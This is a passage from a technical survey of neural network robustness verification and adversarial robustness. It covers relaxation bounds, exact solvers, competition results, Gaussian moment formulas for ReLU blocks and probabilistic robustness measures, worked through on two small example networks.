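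Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit also applies to some verifiers that never relax the ReLU. These verifiers assign a penalty multiplier to each violated network equation and optimise over the multipliers, a technique called Lagrangian duality. When they penalise the equations layer by layer, their best bound is the same as the linear program's.

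They then used more than 22 CPU-years to test whether the limit matters in practice. They solved the linear program, and the programs for every intermediate range, to optimality on small networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared the results with those from a fast greedy relaxation, attacks and an exact solver. The figures below are for robust error, the share of test images that are misclassified or have a misclassified neighbour in the box.

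| Network and training | $\varepsilon$ | Greedy relaxation: at most | Full linear program: at most | Exact solver, one-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 500, adversarial training | 0.1 | 67.5% | 60.1% | 14.4–30.8% |
| Two hidden layers of 100, ordinary training | 0.03 | 75.9% | 65.7% | 20.4–48.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100, trained on relaxed bounds | 0.1 | 18.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

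In the first two rows, the full linear program improves the greedy bound by 7 to 10 percentage points, but most of the gap remains. The result in the last row is much better, but only because training rewarded networks that a relaxation can bound well. Results were similar for untrained networks with random weights. The theorem does not give the size of the gap, which is zero for network B, so experiments like these are needed to judge the theorem's practical importance.

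### Relaxing neurons together

Salman and colleagues attribute part of the looseness to the box of ranges used in each layer's relaxation, which ignores correlations between neurons in the same layer. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time, by enclosing the ReLU over all the neuron's inputs instead of over the interval of their weighted sum. This stronger relaxation verified substantially more in the paper's experiments. For A, however, it still allows the first two units to output 1 each and the third to output 0.5 at the origin, so the interval stays at [−0.5, 2].

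What A needs are constraints that link several units. Call the hidden outputs $y_1,y_2,y_3$. Everywhere on the square,

$$y_1+y_2\le 1+x_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad y_1+y_2\ge 2y_3 .$$

The first inequality holds because the left side is $2x_1$, $x_1+|x_2|$ or 0, depending on the region. The second holds because the sum of two ReLUs is at least the ReLU of their summed inputs, here $2x_1$. By the first inequality, the output is at most $1+x_1-y_3$, which is at most 1 because $y_3\ge x_1$. By the second, the output is at least $y_3$, which is at least 0. Adding these two constraints tightens the bounds from [−0.5, 2] to the exact range, [0, 1].

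In principle, optimising a block's output over the smallest convex region around the whole hidden layer always gives the exact range, because the output is linear in the hidden outputs. But that region can be hard to find, since describing it can take an enormous number of inequalities. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that with more hidden layers, even the smallest convex region for each layer may not give the exact range.

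Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, constrains neurons jointly without searching for individual inequalities. It uses the fact that $y$ is the ReLU of $z$ exactly when $y\ge0$, $y\ge z$ and $y(y-z)=0$. The method replaces products of variables with entries of a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Chiu and colleagues estimate that the computation grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons, which makes networks of more than about 10,000 neurons impractical even with the best solvers.

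SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's backward pass and uses semidefinite programming only to improve the constant term of each linear bound, which adds one parameter per layer. It applies to a ball of inputs rather than a box, where the squared changes to all inputs add up to at most $\rho^2$. Bounds built for boxes are loose on the ball because the smallest box around it has corners $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

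For example, the ordinary relaxation of $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the disc of radius 1 gives the lower bound $-\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2-1$, whose minimum on the disc is about −1.71. SDP-CROWN raises the constant from −1 to about −0.71, which raises the minimum to −1.41, the function's true minimum on the disc.

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on networks they had trained to be insensitive to small input changes. On a network with about 65,000 neurons for small colour photographs, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 test images at 73 seconds each. α-CROWN verified 2.5%, and attacks showed that no method could verify more than 72.5%. On a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds per image. A full semidefinite program, which is feasible for small networks, verified 53%, against an upper limit of 54%, but took about 18 minutes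 per image. These figures don't apply to boxes, where linear bounds don't have the same disadvantage.

### Exact computation

An exact method has to account for the two states of every unstable neuron. Mixed-integer programming does so with a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,\delta,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-\delta).$$

The second and fourth constraints force $y=z$ if $\delta=1$, and the first and third force $y=0$ if $\delta=0$. Together with the affine layers and the box, these constraints describe the network exactly, so a general-purpose solver can minimise or maximise the output. If $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints combine into the upper edge of the triangle. The exact method therefore starts from the linear program above, and narrower ranges $[l,u]$ help both the linear program and the exact method.

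Branch and bound makes the case distinctions explicit. It computes a relaxed bound and, if that doesn't settle the question, splits the problem on an unstable neuron and bounds each part separately. In A, splitting on the third unit divides the square at $x_1=0$. On the right half the unit simply outputs $x_1$, and the other two units now have the range [−1, 2]. Their upper lines give

$$g_A(x)\le\tfrac43(x_1+1)-x_1=\tfrac43+\tfrac13x_1\le\tfrac53 ,$$

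and lower slopes of ½ give a lower end of 0. The left half has the interval [0, 4/3]. A single split has therefore made the lower end exact and reduced the upper end from 2 to 5/3. If the task were to prove that the output stays below 1.8, the search could stop here. Five pieces are enough to bring the upper end down to 1.

| Method | Network A | Tightness | Network B | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
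| IBP | [−1, 4] | 0.20 | [0, 4] | 0.50 |
| Relaxation, all lower slopes 0 | [−1, 3] | 0.25 | [0, 2] | 1 |
| Relaxation, parallel lines (Fast-Lin) | [−1, 2.5] | 0.29 | [0, 2] | 1 |
| Relaxation, best slopes | [−0.5, 2] | 0.40 | [0, 2] | 1 |
| Best slopes after one split | [0, 5/3] | 0.60 | [0, 2] | 1 |
| Exact range | [0, 1] | 1 | [0, 2] | 1 |

The search always ends, because the network is linear on each piece once every neuron's state is fixed, so the linear program is exact there. But $k$ unstable neurons can produce up to $2^k$ pieces.

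### Why it is hard, and why small networks are feasible

The problem is NP-hard even for a single block, by reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals to hold. In the reduction, an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 represents each logical variable, and $1-x_i$ represents its negation. For each clause, the network includes a hidden unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\text{sum of the three literals})$, which is zero when the clause holds. For each variable, it includes the term $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$, which equals the smaller of $x_i$ and $1-x_i$ and is zero only at 0 and 1.

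The sum of these terms is a block whose output is never negative and can reach 0 exactly when a satisfying assignment exists. An algorithm that always found the exact lower end of the output range quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The triangle relaxation cannot distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, because setting every $x_i$ to ½ satisfies all the relaxed constraints and gives a lower end of 0 for every formula.

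Computing the exact range is hard in the worst case as networks grow, but many small networks are manageable. Stable neurons need no splitting, and on a small box most neurons may be stable. Having few inputs also helps. In a block with $n$ inputs and $k$ hidden units, each hidden unit switches along one hyperplane, and the $k$ hyperplanes cut the input space into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom ki$ pieces. With two inputs and 100 hidden units, that is at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than the $2^{100}$ possible combinations of units being on or off.

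Even a network with few neurons can be hard to verify. Salman and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, with an hour of solver time per image, they could only narrow its robust error to between 53% and 94%. The solver did finish on all images for networks of the same size that were trained with relaxed bounds. Relusplitter, a competition benchmark, rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same, and this alone makes verification harder.

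### Where sound verification stands

The annual competition gives the broadest view of the field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest edition had 13 entries and 3,618 verification problems on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It combines optimised slopes with branch and bound on graphics processors, and for smaller networks it passes its tightened ranges to a mixed-integer solver. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines similar techniques, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ninth place went to SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that tries an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never branches.

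The 2025 results show what the winning approach can prove or refute with a counterexample. The table uses the scoring rule from Kaulen and colleagues that accepts a counterexample only if it holds up exactly when rerun.

| Benchmark | Network | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | one hidden layer of 128, 30 inputs | 1,080 | 100% |
| SAT ReLU (3-SAT formulas) | one hidden layer, up to 100 inputs | 100 | 100% |
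| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | six layers, 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 186 | 100% |
| CORA (images) | seven layers of 250 | 180 | 85% |
| TinyImageNet | residual network, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | residual networks, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 200 | 64.5% |

The last two benchmarks leave out problems that plain CROWN can already solve, so their percentages understate what is possible on typical images. Tools now routinely give exact answers for blocks of the size that safeNLP uses, within 20 seconds per problem. On ACAS Xu, the original verification times ran from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 three tools settled all 186 problems within 116 seconds per problem, and a tool called nnenum needed less than two seconds on the first few.

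Proofs from these tools are only as reliable as the software. One 2025 benchmark contains only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and CORA reported 18. Because of rounding, a counterexample can also violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues introduced a separate category for counterexamples that miss a violation by no more than $10^{-4}$ in the output. Tools lose no points for submitting these counterexamples, but they do not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

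## Mean and variance of one block under random inputs, and their distance from the extremes

The exact range of network A on the square is [0, 1], but whether outputs near 1 are common or rare depends on how the inputs are distributed. For one block with fixed weights and Gaussian inputs, exact formulas give the mean and variance of the output. The two example networks are small enough to work out by hand under uniform inputs as well, which shows how much the choice of distribution matters.

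### One hidden unit

Let the input $x$ be Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$. An affine layer keeps it Gaussian, so the hidden units receive a Gaussian vector $z=A_1x+b_1$ with mean $\mu=A_1m+b_1$ and covariance $\Sigma=A_1CA_1^\top$. The ReLU is the only step that makes the block's mean and variance difficult to compute.

Take a single unit whose input has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $s=\mu/\sigma$. Write $\varphi$ for the density of a standard Gaussian variable and $\Phi(s)$ for the probability that it is below $s$. Substituting $z=\mu+\sigma t$ gives

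$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)]=\int_{-s}^{\infty}(\mu+\sigma t)\,\varphi(t)\,dt=\mu\,\Phi(s)+\sigma\,\varphi(s),$$

because the integral of $t\varphi(t)$ from $-s$ upwards is $\varphi(s)$. Squaring the bracket and integrating by parts once gives the second moment:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2]=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(s)+\mu\sigma\,\varphi(s).$$

If the input to the ReLU is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the output has mean $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399\,\sigma$ and second moment $\sigma^2/2$. The output variance is then about $0.341\,\sigma^2$, roughly a third of the input variance.

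### Two correlated units

The variance of the output also depends on how the hidden units vary together, so computing it requires the expected product $\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)]$ for every pair of units.

There is a short derivation when both means are zero. It uses Price's theorem, which concerns the expected value of a function of Gaussian variables. The derivative of this expected value with respect to the covariance $c$ of $z_i$ and $z_j$ equals the expected value of the function's mixed second derivative. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so here the mixed derivative is 1 when both inputs are positive and 0 otherwise. With $\rho=c/(\sigma_i\sigma_j)$ for the correlation,

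$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)]=P(z_i>0,\ z_j>0)=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

At $c=0$ the units are independent and the expected product is $\sigma_i\sigma_j/(2\pi)$. Integrating from there gives

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)]=\frac{\sigma_i\sigma_j}{2\pi}\left[\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\left(\frac{\pi}{2}+\arcsin\rho\right)\right].$$

At $\rho=-1$ the result is 0, which is right for network B, whose two units are never on together.

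For arbitrary means the formula is longer. Let $s_i=\mu_i/\sigma_i$ and $\omega_{ij}=(s_i-\rho s_j)/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Write $\varphi_2$ and $\Phi_2$ for the density and cumulative probability of two standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$. Then, for $|\rho|<1$,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)]={}&(\mu_i\mu_j+\rho\sigma_i\sigma_j)\,\Phi_2(s_i,s_j)+\sigma_i\sigma_j(1-\rho^2)\,\varphi_2(s_i,s_j)\\&+\mu_j\sigma_i\,\varphi(s_i)\,\Phi(\omega_{ji})+\mu_i\sigma_j\,\varphi(s_j)\,\Phi(\omega_{ij}).\end{aligned}$$

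The function $\Phi_2$ has no elementary expression, but standard numerical libraries compute it.

Subtracting the products of the means from these expected products gives the covariance matrix $\Gamma$ of the hidden outputs. If $\gamma$ is the vector of their means, the output of the block has

$$\text{mean}=a_2^\top\gamma+b_2,\qquad \text{variance}=a_2^\top\,\Gamma\,a_2 .$$

### How the formulas developed

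In *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024) trace the one-unit mean in neural network research to Frey and Hinton's 1999 paper on nonlinear Gaussian belief networks. In 2018 Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem published the mean of a whole block for any Gaussian input. Their second moment comes from the zero-mean formula above and requires an input with mean zero and a first layer without biases. This rules out the most common application, adding noise to an image, because the mean of the noisy input is the image itself.

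Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, removed the restriction by expressing the expected product as an infinite series. They tested the series on LeNet, a small digit classifier, which they turned into a block by linearising the layers on either side of its last ReLU. For noise of about 0.01 per pixel, the average relative difference from a sampling estimate of the variance was 0.20 with the zero-mean formula and 0.025 with the series.

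The series has different forms for correlations below and above $1/\sqrt2$ in absolute value, and it diverges at exactly $1/\sqrt2$. Alfadly and colleagues call correlations of this size improbable, which is fair for random weights, but network A's third unit has one with each of the other two whenever the inputs are independent with equal variances. The zero-mean formula still works there, so the problem arises only for noise centred away from the origin.

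The second-moment formula printed in *Network Moments* also has an error in the output bias term. It adds $b_2$ when it should add $b_2^2$ plus $2b_2$ times the mean without the bias. For network A with $b_2=1$ and the Gaussian inputs used below, the printed formula gives a variance of −0.69. Adding a constant does not change the variance, so computing it with $b_2=0$ avoids the error.

Wright and colleagues expand the covariance in powers of the correlation instead:

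$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,y_j)=\sum_{q\ge1}\frac{\rho^q}{q!}\left(\sigma_i^q\,\frac{\partial^q\,\mathbb E[y_i]}{\partial\mu_i^q}\right)\left(\sigma_j^q\,\frac{\partial^q\,\mathbb E[y_j]}{\partial\mu_j^q}\right),$$

where $y_i$ is the output of unit $i$. For a ReLU the first term is $\rho\sigma_i\sigma_j\Phi(s_i)\Phi(s_j)$, the covariance before the ReLU multiplied by the probability that each unit is on. The series has no singular correlation at $1/\sqrt2$ and applies to several other activation functions. In a test with correlation 0.5 and unit variances, the largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. Wright and colleagues write that no exact solution existed before theirs, which overlooks the 2020 series for ReLUs.

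The closed form given above is the newest of these results. Thompson and McCrory (2026) obtain it in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* by multiplying a known formula for truncated Gaussian variables by the probability that both inputs are positive. They also treat the cases the formula leaves out, such as perfectly correlated units, which occur in network B.

The formulas were tested on networks with 12 hidden units that estimate the health of lithium-ion battery cells from two inputs. At each of 40 test points, the exact mean and variance of the output were compared with estimates from random sampling. The table gives the root-mean-square differences.

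| Random samples | Difference in means | Difference in variances |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00220 | 0.000306 |
| 10,000 | 0.000645 | 0.000105 |
| 100,000 | 0.000201 | 0.0000326 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000068 | 0.0000100 |

The differences shrink almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, with fitted exponents of −0.504 and −0.497. That is how pure sampling error behaves, and a mistake in the formulas would have left a difference that stopped shrinking. (The text of the paper puts both differences below $10^{-5}$ at a million samples, but the tabulated figure for the means is nearly seven times that.)

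### The example networks

For inputs spread uniformly over the square, adding up areas from the earlier case analysis of network A shows that its output is at most $u$ on a region of area $(1+u)^2$, for $u$ between 0 and 1. The square has area 4, so

$$P(g_A\le u)=\left(\frac{1+u}{2}\right)^2 .$$

A quarter of all inputs therefore give exactly 0. Integrating gives a mean of 5/12 and a second moment of 7/24. The variance is $7/24-25/144=17/144$, and the standard deviation is 0.344.

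An input that is uniform between −1 and 1 has variance 1/3, so the natural Gaussian counterpart has two independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1/3 each. The hidden units of A then receive inputs with standard deviations $\sqrt{2/3}$, $\sqrt{2/3}$ and $\sqrt{1/3}$, and the mean output is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2/3}-\sqrt{1/3}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.421 .$$

For the second moment, the squares of the three units contribute $\tfrac13+\tfrac13+\tfrac16=\tfrac56$. The first two units receive uncorrelated inputs, and their expected product is $1/(3\pi)$. Each of them has correlation $1/\sqrt2$ with the third unit, which gives an expected product of $1/(6\pi)+1/8$. With the output weights 1, 1 and −1,

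$$\mathbb E[g_A^2]=\frac56+\frac{2}{3\pi}-4\left(\frac1{6\pi}+\frac18\right)=\frac13 .$$

The variance is $1/3-0.421^2\approx0.156$ and the standard deviation is 0.395. Ignoring the covariances between hidden units would have given 0.754. The IBP interval for A is loose for a similar reason.

| Network | Inputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | uniform on the square | 0.417 | 0.344 | 0 to 1 |
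| A | Gaussian, same variance | 0.421 | 0.395 | 0 upwards, no limit |
| B | uniform on the square | 0.667 | 0.471 | 0 to 2 |
| B | Gaussian, same variance | 0.651 | 0.492 | 0 upwards, no limit |

The means agree closely, but about 16% of the Gaussian draws fall outside the square, and no finite box contains all possible draws. Neither network has a largest output over all Gaussian inputs, so a worst-case bound, unlike a Gaussian average, requires a bounded set of inputs.

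The variance gives a lower limit on the width of the exact range, because the standard deviation of a quantity confined to an interval is at most half the interval's width. For inputs drawn from the box, the exact range must therefore be at least two standard deviations wide, which for A means at least 0.69. A sound bound gives an upper limit on the width, which the mean and variance alone cannot provide.

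### What the formulas need

The formulas assume that somebody knows the input distribution, that the hidden units receive jointly Gaussian inputs, and that all the correlations are available.

With uniform inputs, the correlations between the inputs to the hidden units are not enough to compute the variance of A. The first two units of A receive $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, which are uncorrelated under both distributions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are Gaussian, the sum and difference are also independent, so the two hidden outputs have covariance 0. On the square, $x_1+x_2$ can be near 2 only in one corner, where $x_1-x_2$ is near 0. The sum and difference are therefore dependent, and the hidden outputs have covariance −1/36. Using the Gaussian formula for uniform inputs overstates the variance of A by about a third.

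The error should be smaller when a block has many independent inputs and no single weight dominates, because the central limit theorem makes the weighted sums nearly Gaussian. A block with two inputs is close to the worst case among blocks with more than one input.

Gaussian mixtures allow exact calculations for other input distributions. A mixture draws each input from one of several Gaussians, so the output's mean and second moment are weighted averages of their values under each Gaussian. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2025) derives the full output distribution. A ReLU network is affine on each region where the same units are on, so the output follows a mixture of truncated Gaussians. Gaussian mixtures can approximate any density, but computing the output distribution exactly requires a sum over all the regions, whose number can grow very quickly with the size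 of the network.

Dependent inputs are easy to handle if they are jointly Gaussian, because their covariances enter $C$. In general, the separate distributions of the inputs are not enough to determine the mean output. For example, if each input to network B is uniform between −1 and 1, the mean output is 2/3 when the inputs are independent, 1 when they are always equal, and 0 when one is always the negative of the other. For real noise, the correlations between neighbouring pixels or sensors may be harder to establish than the size of the noise.

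These results cover one block. After a second ReLU layer, the inputs to the units are no longer Gaussian, so the formulas become approximations.

### The gap for a linear function

On the square, the maximum output of A is only 1.7 standard deviations above its mean. In high dimensions the distance is much larger. The earlier calculation for a sum with equal weights extends to any linear function.

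Let $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ on a box of radius $\varepsilon$ with $n$ inputs. Half the width of the exact range is now $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and the standard deviation under independent uniform noise is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt3$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $w$. The ratio is

$$\frac{\text{half-range}}{\text{standard deviation}}=\sqrt3\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

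This ratio is $\sqrt3$ if only one weight is nonzero and $\sqrt{3n}$ if all weights have the same size. For independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\tau$, the sum of absolute values is about $n\tau\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and the length of the weight vector is about $\tau\sqrt n$, so the ratio is close to $\sqrt{6n/\pi}$. This formula gives 39 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and 77 for the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph.

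So the gap depends on the weights as well as the dimension. For example, if a classifier relies on a single pixel, random noise in a box is nearly as harmful as an attack. This is presumably why *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* assumes a randomly chosen weight vector for its $\sqrt n$ result on linear classifiers.

For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, the shape of $w$ no longer matters. The shortest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's decision lies along $w$, and a random perturbation has only about $1/\sqrt n$ of its length in that direction, so random noise must be about $\sqrt n$ times longer to change the decision. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this with explicit constants. If the noise may change the label with probability at most 5%, its allowed length is at least $0.37\sqrt n$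 times the adversarial distance, or about 10 times for 784 inputs.

Fawzi analyses an intermediate case, in which the adversary chooses the worst perturbation within a random subspace of dimension $r$. The projection of $w$ onto this subspace has about $\sqrt{r/n}$ of the length of $w$, so the adversary needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{n/r}$ times as long as an unrestricted one for the same effect. With $n = 784$, increasing $r$ from 1 to 100 reduces this factor from 28 to 2.8.

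### Random ReLU networks

A ReLU network with random weights and many inputs is nearly linear around a typical input, so the gap between typical and extreme outputs of a linear function also appears in the network.

Consider a network $f$ without biases and an input $x$. Doubling $x$ doubles the output, and as a consequence $f(x)=\nabla f(x)^\top x$, where $\nabla f(x)$ is the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each input. If the network were exactly linear, the shortest step to an output of zero would have length

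$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2},$$

which is the component of $x$ along the gradient. With independent Gaussian weights the gradient points in a uniformly random direction, so this component is only about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt n$. For $n=784$, a step of around 4% of the input's length should flip the sign of the output.

The hard part is proving that the gradient hardly changes over such a step, even though some ReLUs switch. A step of this length in a direction fixed in advance switches only about 1% of the units in the first layer. But an attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, so the proofs have to cover steps that depend on the weights.

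Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first theorem of this kind. For any fixed nonzero input and almost all draws of the weights, following the gradient flips the sign of the output within a distance of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. They required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the result to a block with more hidden units than inputs and showed that one gradient step is enough. For ReLUs, the number of hidden units must be somewhat larger than $n$ and far smaller than an exponential in a power of $n$. They also note that the gradient can be replaced by $\sum_i a_iw_i$, the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by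 its output weight. This direction does not depend on the input, so it can work for many inputs.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, covered networks of any fixed depth whose widths are not too different. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width by examining only the gradient direction, which is all the attack uses, rather than showing that the network is nearly linear in every direction around $x$. For convolutional networks, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reached the same distance with a single step, but only for smooth activation functions. They conjectured that similar ideas would work for ReLUs.

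The theorems measure Euclidean length, but the near-linearity also gives an estimate for boxes, where each input can move by up to $\varepsilon$. If the input is scaled so that its entries have typical size 1, moving each entry by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient entry's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$. This is enough to flip the output's sign at $\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$, or 0.045 for 784 inputs. With the same $\varepsilon$, uniform noise changes the output by an amount whose standard deviation is 39 times smaller than that change. The noise would need to be about as large as the input to flip the sign regularly.

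These theorems establish less about an actual small network than their titles suggest, because they are asymptotic and some of the constants are enormous. Bartlett and colleagues assume a smallest width of at least $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$, multiplied by a factor for the failure probability, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ the largest width and $C$ a constant. With one hidden layer, $d_{\max}=784$ and $C=1$, the power alone is more than $10^{197}$. Depth also has to stay fixed. The same paper proves that sufficiently deep random networks can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

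Daniely and Schacham's theorem assumes independent random weights, which trained networks do not have. They also ran a small experiment on networks with 2 to 8 layers and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to length 28, so $\|x\|_2/\sqrt n=1$. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the image. This fits the prediction, even though the equal layer widths also violate the theorem's assumptions. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason as random ones.

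The linear approximation also requires the box to be small compared with its distance from the origin. The example square is centred on the origin, and all the hidden units of A and B are unstable there, so no single gradient describes either network on the square.

### Between the average and the worst case

If the average and the worst case are this far apart, a single number in between could be useful. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale. Let $\delta$ be a random perturbation and $\mathcal L(x+\delta)\ge0$ the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is on the perturbed input. Their measure is the norm

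$$\left(\mathbb E_\delta\big[\mathcal L(x+\delta)^q\big]\right)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this is the average loss over perturbations. As $q$ grows, the largest losses dominate, and the limit is the worst loss, ignoring perturbations that have probability zero.

The output of network A is never negative, so it can stand in for a loss. Under uniform inputs its distribution gives

$$\mathbb E[g_A^q]=\frac12\left(\frac1{q+1}+\frac1{q+2}\right),$$

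and the norm rises from 0.417 at $q=1$ to 0.540 at $q=2$, 0.783 at $q=10$ and 0.955 at $q=100$. It approaches the maximum of 1 slowly, even with two inputs.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) object in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that the norm is hard to evaluate during training and that no particular $q$ has a clear meaning for robustness. A related measure, $\tfrac1t\log\mathbb E_\delta[e^{t\mathcal L(x+\delta)}]$, has the same two limits, but they report that its gradient becomes unstable for large $t$. They propose instead to ignore a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations ($\rho$ is no longer a correlation here) and take the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. This level is $2\sqrt{1-\rho}-1$ for network A and $2-2\sqrt\rho$ for network B. Ignoring the worst 1% of inputs lowers the maximum from 1 to 0.99 for A and from 2 to 1.8 for B. The drop is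 larger for B because B comes close to its maximum only near two corners of the square, whereas A does so along three sides.

This parameter is much easier to interpret than $q$. When Robey and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 to withstand 99% of the points in each box, their method beat all the baselines by six percentage points on that criterion. The level at $\rho=1/2$ is the median loss. They write that it recovers the average loss if the distribution of perturbations is symmetric, but this is wrong, because a symmetric distribution of inputs does not make the median loss equal to the mean. For B under uniform inputs, the median is 0.586 and the mean is 0.667.

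In high dimensions, these measures stay close to the average unless their parameter is extreme. For a linear function with 784 inputs and Gaussian weights, the worst case is 39 standard deviations from the mean. The 99th percentile of the output is about 2.3 standard deviations from the mean, or 6% of the way to the worst case. The $q$-norm of the absolute deviation from the mean is about 6 standard deviations at $q=100$. A classifier can therefore withstand 99% of the perturbations in a box and still have almost no protection against an attacker who searches the same box.

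Both measures also require a known distribution of perturbations. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, a 2025 paper, proposes a conservative risk estimate for when that distribution is unknown.

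## Expected tight bounds, which replace the ReLU by a fixed mask

IBP needs little enough compute to run at every training step, but its intervals are very wide, and tighter relaxations and exact solvers need far more compute. Alsubaihi and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by giving up soundness. Their expected tight bounds (ETB) are usually much narrower than IBP's, but they can miss outputs the network produces. The 2021 paper is a shorter version of *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues, 2019), which describes the method and its tests more fully.

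### The construction

For a block and a box with centre $x$ and radius $\varepsilon$, the method has four steps.

1. Compute the upper bounds of the hidden units' inputs, exactly as IBP does: $u_1=A_1x+b_1+\varepsilon|A_1|\mathbf 1$.
2. Build the mask $M$, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit whose upper bound is at least zero and a 0 for every other unit.
3. Put the mask in place of the ReLU. This turns the block into an affine function, $\tilde g(x')=a_2^\top M(A_1x'+b_1)+b_2$.
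4. Take the exact range of $\tilde g$ on the box, which has a simple formula because $\tilde g$ is affine:

$$\tilde g(x)\mp\varepsilon\,\big|a_2^\top MA_1\big|\,\mathbf 1 .$$

The mask depends on the box but stays the same for every input inside it. For a stable neuron, the mask has the same effect as the ReLU. It sets the output to 0 if the neuron's input is always negative, and leaves the input unchanged if it is never negative. ETB therefore gives the exact range when the box has no unstable neurons. For example, ETB gives [0.4, 0.6] for network A on the small box around (0.5, 0), which has none.

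An unstable neuron also gets a 1, so the mask lets through negative values that the ReLU would have replaced with zero. Writing $z_i$ for the input of hidden unit $i$, the error is

$$g(x')-\tilde g(x')=\sum_{i\ \text{unstable}}a_{2,i}\,\max(-z_i,\,0).$$

As a linear relaxation, ETB uses the line $y=z$ as both the lower and the upper bound of each unstable ReLU. That line is a valid lower bound but not a valid upper bound. The lower end of the ETB interval is therefore sound if no unstable neuron has a negative output weight, and the upper end is sound if none has a positive one. If the unstable neurons' output weights have mixed signs, neither end is guaranteed to be sound.

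The omitted term is easy to bound, since each $\max(-z_i,0)$ lies between 0 and the absolute value of the unit's lower bound. Adding it back makes the interval sound but removes the advantage over IBP. On the example square, the corrected intervals are [−2, 5] for A and [0, 4] for B, while IBP gives [−1, 4] and [0, 4].

### Why the interval is narrow
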